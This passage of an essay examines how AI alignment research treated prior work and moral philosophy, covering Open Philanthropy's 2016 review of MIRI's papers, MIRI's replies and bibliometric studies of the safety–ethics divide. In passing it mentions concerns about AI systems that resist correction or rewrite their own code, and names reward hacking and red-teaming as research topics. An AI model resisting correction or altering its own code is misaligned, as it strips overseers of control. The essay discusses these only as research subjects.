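The title of "Cheating Death in Damascus" refers to an old story about a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that predicts where each person will be. If the man expects to stay in Damascus, causal decision theory recommends fleeing to Aleppo, because Death is then probably waiting in Damascus. Once he decides to flee, it recommends staying. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that Death's book will match whatever its decision procedure outputs,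 so fleeing would only waste the price of the journey. Levinstein and Soares add new cases against both causal and evidential decision theory, including one in which causal decision theory ranks the best action below another in every state of the world.

The abstract of a surviving manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that both standard theories face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract omits "fatal". Whoever asked for the change, it slightly alters the argument by removing the kind of claim that Schwarz had objected to, since defenders of both theories deny that any known case is fatal.

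The idea reached a journal when a trained co-author joined, as the selection explanation predicts. But the effect of Levinstein's training can't be separated from that of the outlet, because he joined for a paper meant for philosophers from the start.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's research, so Open Philanthropy arranged its own review. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy and, at the funder's request, favoured work by newer staff. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, shared the reading with seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, whose paper Bostrom had cited in 2012 and who now worked for the funder, spent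 about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reports on the finished papers. The first paper describes a program that checks proofs, including proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. The other two are about predicting mathematical facts. Nobody has calculated the 10^100th digit of π, so it seems sensible to give "it is a 7" a probability of about 1/10, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the answer is already fixed. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign such probabilities while respecting the logical relations between statements. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* covers how to learn which forecasters to trust when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.

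One question on the external reviewers' form was whether each paper "built on and drew from" the most relevant prior work, which is close to asking whether it engaged with that work.

| | Proof checker | *Inductive Coherence* | *Asymptotic Convergence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published as | Conference paper | Preprint | Preprint |
| External reviewers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does it use the most relevant work? | Yes | One didn't answer; one said it uses some | One said its authors know the field but misreport part of it; one said there was nothing to build on |
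| Work missing or misreported | None | E. M. Gold on learning languages; research on proof complexity | Missing: Quanrud and Khashabi. Misreported: Joulani and colleagues |
| How hard to reproduce? | Under a year, for one of about 20 people in the world | No estimate | A couple of weeks for an expert, or a day or two for a graduate student |

The paper with the best treatment of prior work was by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, who came from the field and had helped to develop the software the paper used. The reviewer gave Kumar's involvement in the earlier research as one reason the paper built on it properly. It was also the only one of the three papers that had already passed a conference's referees, so here too the effect of the co-author can't be separated from that of the outlet.

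The two reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* contradicted each other. One believed that nobody else had studied delays without an upper limit. The other listed nine works on delayed feedback and explained that at least two of them covered unlimited delays, including one that MIRI's paper had cited as if it didn't. If the journal or conference had chosen only the first reviewer, the mistake would have been published with an expert's approval. The second reviewer also thought that existing terms and definitions would have sufficed, and that the paper had reinvented them in an unclear form. Early alignment writing has drawn the same criticism for its treatment of moral philosophy.

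But most of the criticism was about importance and rigour. The same reviewer found errors in the proof of the main theorem but suspected they could be repaired. Others complained that the methods would take impossibly long to run, which seemed odd for research about the limits of computation. After a cursory look at two or three more of MIRI's papers, one reviewer wrote that its researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

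Open Philanthropy concluded that the work as a whole, except for the proof checker, was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. Part of a supervisor's job is to tell students what has already been done. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead. In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative".

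### MIRI's response

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, quoted 24 passages from the reviews and answered each. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor wrote a note with the missing steps, and MIRI added them to the preprint. One reviewer had asked why the paper didn't use the simplest known method, which gives each forecaster more weight the better it has done. Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to make that method fail. He conceded that the notation was stranger than necessary, explaining that "we aren't natives to this subfield".

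The 24 passages don't include the ones about Gold, proof complexity, or the misreported paper on delays. All the changes Soares describes are to the proof. His predictions from before the review suggest he may have thought a missing reference too minor to discuss. He expected a few reviewers to call *Inductive Coherence* terrible, probably because of a "pet peeve" such as "didn't cite the right related work".

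Soares's predictions were otherwise quite good. He gave *Asymptotic Convergence* only an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from an outsider, and foresaw that reviewers would want him to use standard simplifications. He argued that these simplifications would not fit because MIRI wanted the result for a different purpose. He was wrong about the proof, having written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

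Soares's defence of the research resembles Yudkowsky's defence of his ethics posts, but it is more persuasive. Soares wrote that MIRI looked for questions that didn't suit the established fields, hoping that some deep problems were neglected rather than hard. The two preprints interested him mainly because their methods seemed incompatible. Trying to combine them led to *logical induction*, a more general way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which MIRI released that September. An outside machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy in 2017 to give MIRI $3.75 million over three years. So researchers from outside the field who had missed some of its literature produced something that a specialist admired. Reading Quanrud and Khashabi first might have saved them some notation, but there is little reason to think it would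 have given them the result.

### Less to review

Between 2014 and 2018 MIRI continued to publish both reviewed and unreviewed work. Soares's response cites twelve papers by MIRI's researchers and associates from 2014 to 2016. Six had appeared in conference or workshop proceedings, and the other six were preprints, working papers or drafts. That is a larger reviewed share than in 2013, but it gives only a rough idea of the balance because Soares chose the papers to make a point. One critic who later went through MIRI's publications found no conference papers for 2017.

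In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's new results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them. He worried that some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and he wanted researchers to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to publish. He also preferred to spend time on research rather than on writing for outsiders.

The policy affected citations, although these reasons have nothing to do with them. An anonymous reviewer had spotted the misreported paper on delays, but no outside reviewer can catch such an error in a result that only colleagues see. Under the new policy, MIRI's researchers often had no reason to write for anyone who might know of a precedent.

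## Whether the separation from ethics persisted in peer-reviewed alignment papers

MIRI stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, but by then many researchers elsewhere were presenting alignment papers at refereed conferences. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that AI safety research had grown significantly since 2015, and considered value alignment its most important long-term topic. If the early writers neglected moral philosophy because they were writing blog posts, researchers who write for referees should neglect it less.

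### Counting citations to philosophy

The most direct test would be to count how many refereed alignment papers in a large sample cite moral philosophers, and how many respond to their arguments. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The closest study is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which uses close reading to score 94 influential papers on their philosophical positions. It starts from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, on training AI systems with human feedback or making them helpful and harmless. Researchers who train a model this way have to decide whose preferences count and what the model should do when people ask for something that is bad for them. Railton and Sobel wrote about very similar questions.

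A score for a paper's position doesn't show whether the paper credits anyone for that position. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV and Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter take the same position and would presumably get the same score, but only the chapter names the philosophers who came before.

Citation counts of this kind exist for neighbouring fields. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) breaks down the citations in natural language processing papers by field and finds, for example, that AI has consistently received between 21.9% and 27.5% of their citations to computer science. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) covers research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable. In that field, 32% of computer scientists' citations to philosophy go to the most popular works. A field can therefore cite philosophy often because its papers cite the same few works, while individual papers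 still omit their nearest precedents. A useful count for alignment would have to record which philosophers each paper cites.

### Who writes with whom

There is more evidence about the related separation between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics is research on the harm AI systems do to people, for example by discriminating against them or invading their privacy. It overlaps only partly with moral philosophy, so a safety researcher could work with AI ethicists for years without reading moral philosophers such as Peter Railton.

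Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics. A language model then discarded papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only one set of keywords counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the other 609 (9.5%) counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together, and mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

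Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors in the same field, which they take as evidence of a deep split. Their method exaggerates the split because co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both their scores, so they tend to get the same label. Almost any label based on people's papers would have this effect, even one that depended on the first letter of the titles. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors at random, but this also breaks the link between labels and shared papers, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that link.

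The figure also doesn't show how many people work on both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51%) had matched keywords from both fields, yet the published percentages cover only two groups, safety and ethics. According to Roytburg and Miller, 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations stay within safety, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stay within ethics. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there are therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations (83.1%) stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to one of the two fields, since someone who has written only about safety can't have shared a paper with someone who has written only about ethics.

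Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people provide most of the connections between the fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of them. The figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. Chains of up to five steps connect only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which is better evidence of separation. The gap is modest, and the way they labelled authors may account for some of it.

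They studied co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy measure of influence. They acknowledge that their results are about social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields. Researchers can answer people they have never worked with, as Muehlhauser did with Sobel. The data also begin in 2020, so they can't show whether the fields were further apart when Overcoming Bias was new.

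Roytburg and Miller suggest two reasons for the separation, neither related to publication format. Many AI ethicists think that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers complain that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about philosophers. If this attitude keeps researchers from reading a field, peer review is unlikely to change that unless the referees come from the neglected field.

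### Conferences and topics

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied where safety and ethics papers appear and what they are about, to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. They then classified a sample with a second model. The two sets of classifications agreed well on which papers to consider, but less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count.

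The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. After this much growth, most people who now write refereed safety papers can't have been early alignment writers. If they treat philosophy better or worse than Yudkowsky did, that may be because they are different people with different training, rather than because they write for conferences.

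Safety and ethics papers share many of their venues, although Silva and Oduro conclude that the two fields publish in different places. Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. This is poor evidence that the fields are separate, because the ethics conferences are small and account for only 2.5% of all the papers in the sample. Safety papers make up 3.7% of the papers at the ethics conferences and 3.1% at the others, so safety researchers don't seem to avoid the ethics conferences. Most ethics papers (65.8%) also appeared at the machine learning and language conferences.

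The abstracts are better evidence. Silva and Oduro recorded what each one mentions and what kinds of research it reports.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Part of the contrast in the first row follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so we should expect most ethics papers to mention such harm. To address this in their work on race, they also looked at the words each abstract uses for racial harm, regardless of the paper's field. Of 254 papers about race, only three describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety.

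Some of these papers criticise safety methods, reporting that training meant to align a language model, or filters meant to catch toxic language, can harm people of colour, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present this as a problem of ethics, so a safety researcher who searched only for her own field's terms might never find them, even if they appeared at the same conference as her own paper, just as someone who searched only for "volition" in 2004 might have missed relevant work.

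Whether the charge of neglecting ethics applies to the safety papers also depends on their subjects. Nearly three-quarters (72%) are about interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The closest precedents for a paper on a language model's inner workings are not in moral philosophy, so leaving out Railton is not neglect. Only 37 papers (1.7%) deal with agent foundations, the kind of theory found in MIRI's papers on decision-making. The charge is more relevant to the 398 papers on alignment training, because someone has to decide what the model should learn to value.

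The classification makes it hard to tell how many safety researchers write about such decisions. Silva and Oduro put 313 papers under "normative and philosophical foundations", a heading within AI ethics. A paper on whose values a machine should follow might therefore have counted as ethics, even if its author worked in alignment. If so, the safety papers would look less philosophical than alignment research actually is.

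### What a review of refereed papers leaves out

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to show that AI safety is about much more than preventing human extinction. They searched two academic databases for work on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and finished the search on 1 November 2023. They also followed references from 11 influential papers to include some important preprints.

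They sorted the papers by the kind of risk they address. The most common of the eight kinds was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that make a system unreliable. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers machines that resist correction or rewrite their own code, both among the main concerns at MIRI. The search terms may have favoured this result, because engineers have long used "robust" for systems that cope with bad data.

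The review leaves out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call the two sites central places for discussing AI safety in some communities. Yudkowsky's essay on CEV and Bostrom's post on moral uncertainty would have been ineligible in their original form, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's journal article on Bostrom's idea would have qualified if the search had found it. A sample limited to peer-reviewed papers could therefore make the field's treatment of prior work look better than it is.

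Forums also influence people who later write refereed papers. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared ideas about what matters and what counts as knowledge. It identifies four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: research papers, online community-building (including forums and careers advice), forecasts about AI, and prize competitions. The study describes the community's culture but doesn't measure how much each of these contributes.

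Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, adds in its announcement of a talk on this research that members of the community now work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. Some may have learned on a forum which earlier writers are worth reading, and applied that judgement when they wrote or refereed papers. Refereeing would then do little to widen their reading. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism in Transformer, similarly suggests that researchers worried about extinction escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

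### Proposed rules for the field

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight principles for alignment papers. He argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than ordinary claims about what an AI system can do, because a false safety claim could have catastrophic consequences. Under these principles, researchers would register their plans in advance, release their code and data, report failures as well as successes, and say who funded the work. They would also keep a list of what they don't know and have an independent team try to refute any major result.

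None of the principles requires authors to look for earlier work on their question, name it or respond to it. The eighth, on "epistemic hygiene", comes closest. It mentions "cross disciplinary audits" but doesn't explain what they would involve. Navaie's guide for scoring papers omits the audits, and its version of the eighth principle requires authors to explain how decision-makers should use the results. A paper could therefore reinvent Railton's theory without citing anyone and still get full marks.

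Navaie has begun to check how far alignment papers meet such standards. In his pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. He is now extending the study to at least 30 papers. The study records five things, but not how the papers treat prior work, so extending it won't make up for the missing citation counts.

Navaie's own paper treats prior work seriously, describing several related proposals, including LessWrong essays by Alex Flint and Nora Ammann, and explaining what each left undone. This gives forum writers more credit than Armstrong gave Wei Dai in the reference list of his 2017 report. But Navaie's bibliography has the wrong first names for all four of Ahmed's co-authors, although he thanks an editor and anonymous reviewers for detailed comments. Reviewers who miss errors like these may also miss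 relevant work that a reference list omits.

Roytburg and Miller propose that conferences hold joint sessions on safety and ethics, ask for papers co-written by technical and social scientists, and have mixed panels review them. This could do more to bring out missing precedents. Their own paper appeared at a new conference meant for both fields. They praise the conference but note that its call for papers still tends to keep the topics apart.

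Mindermann and Armstrong's three referees didn't mention philosophers of interpretation such as Davidson. A mixed panel might have helped, but only if one of its members had read Davidson, and an expert on discrimination by algorithms is not much more likely to have read him than an expert on machine learning.
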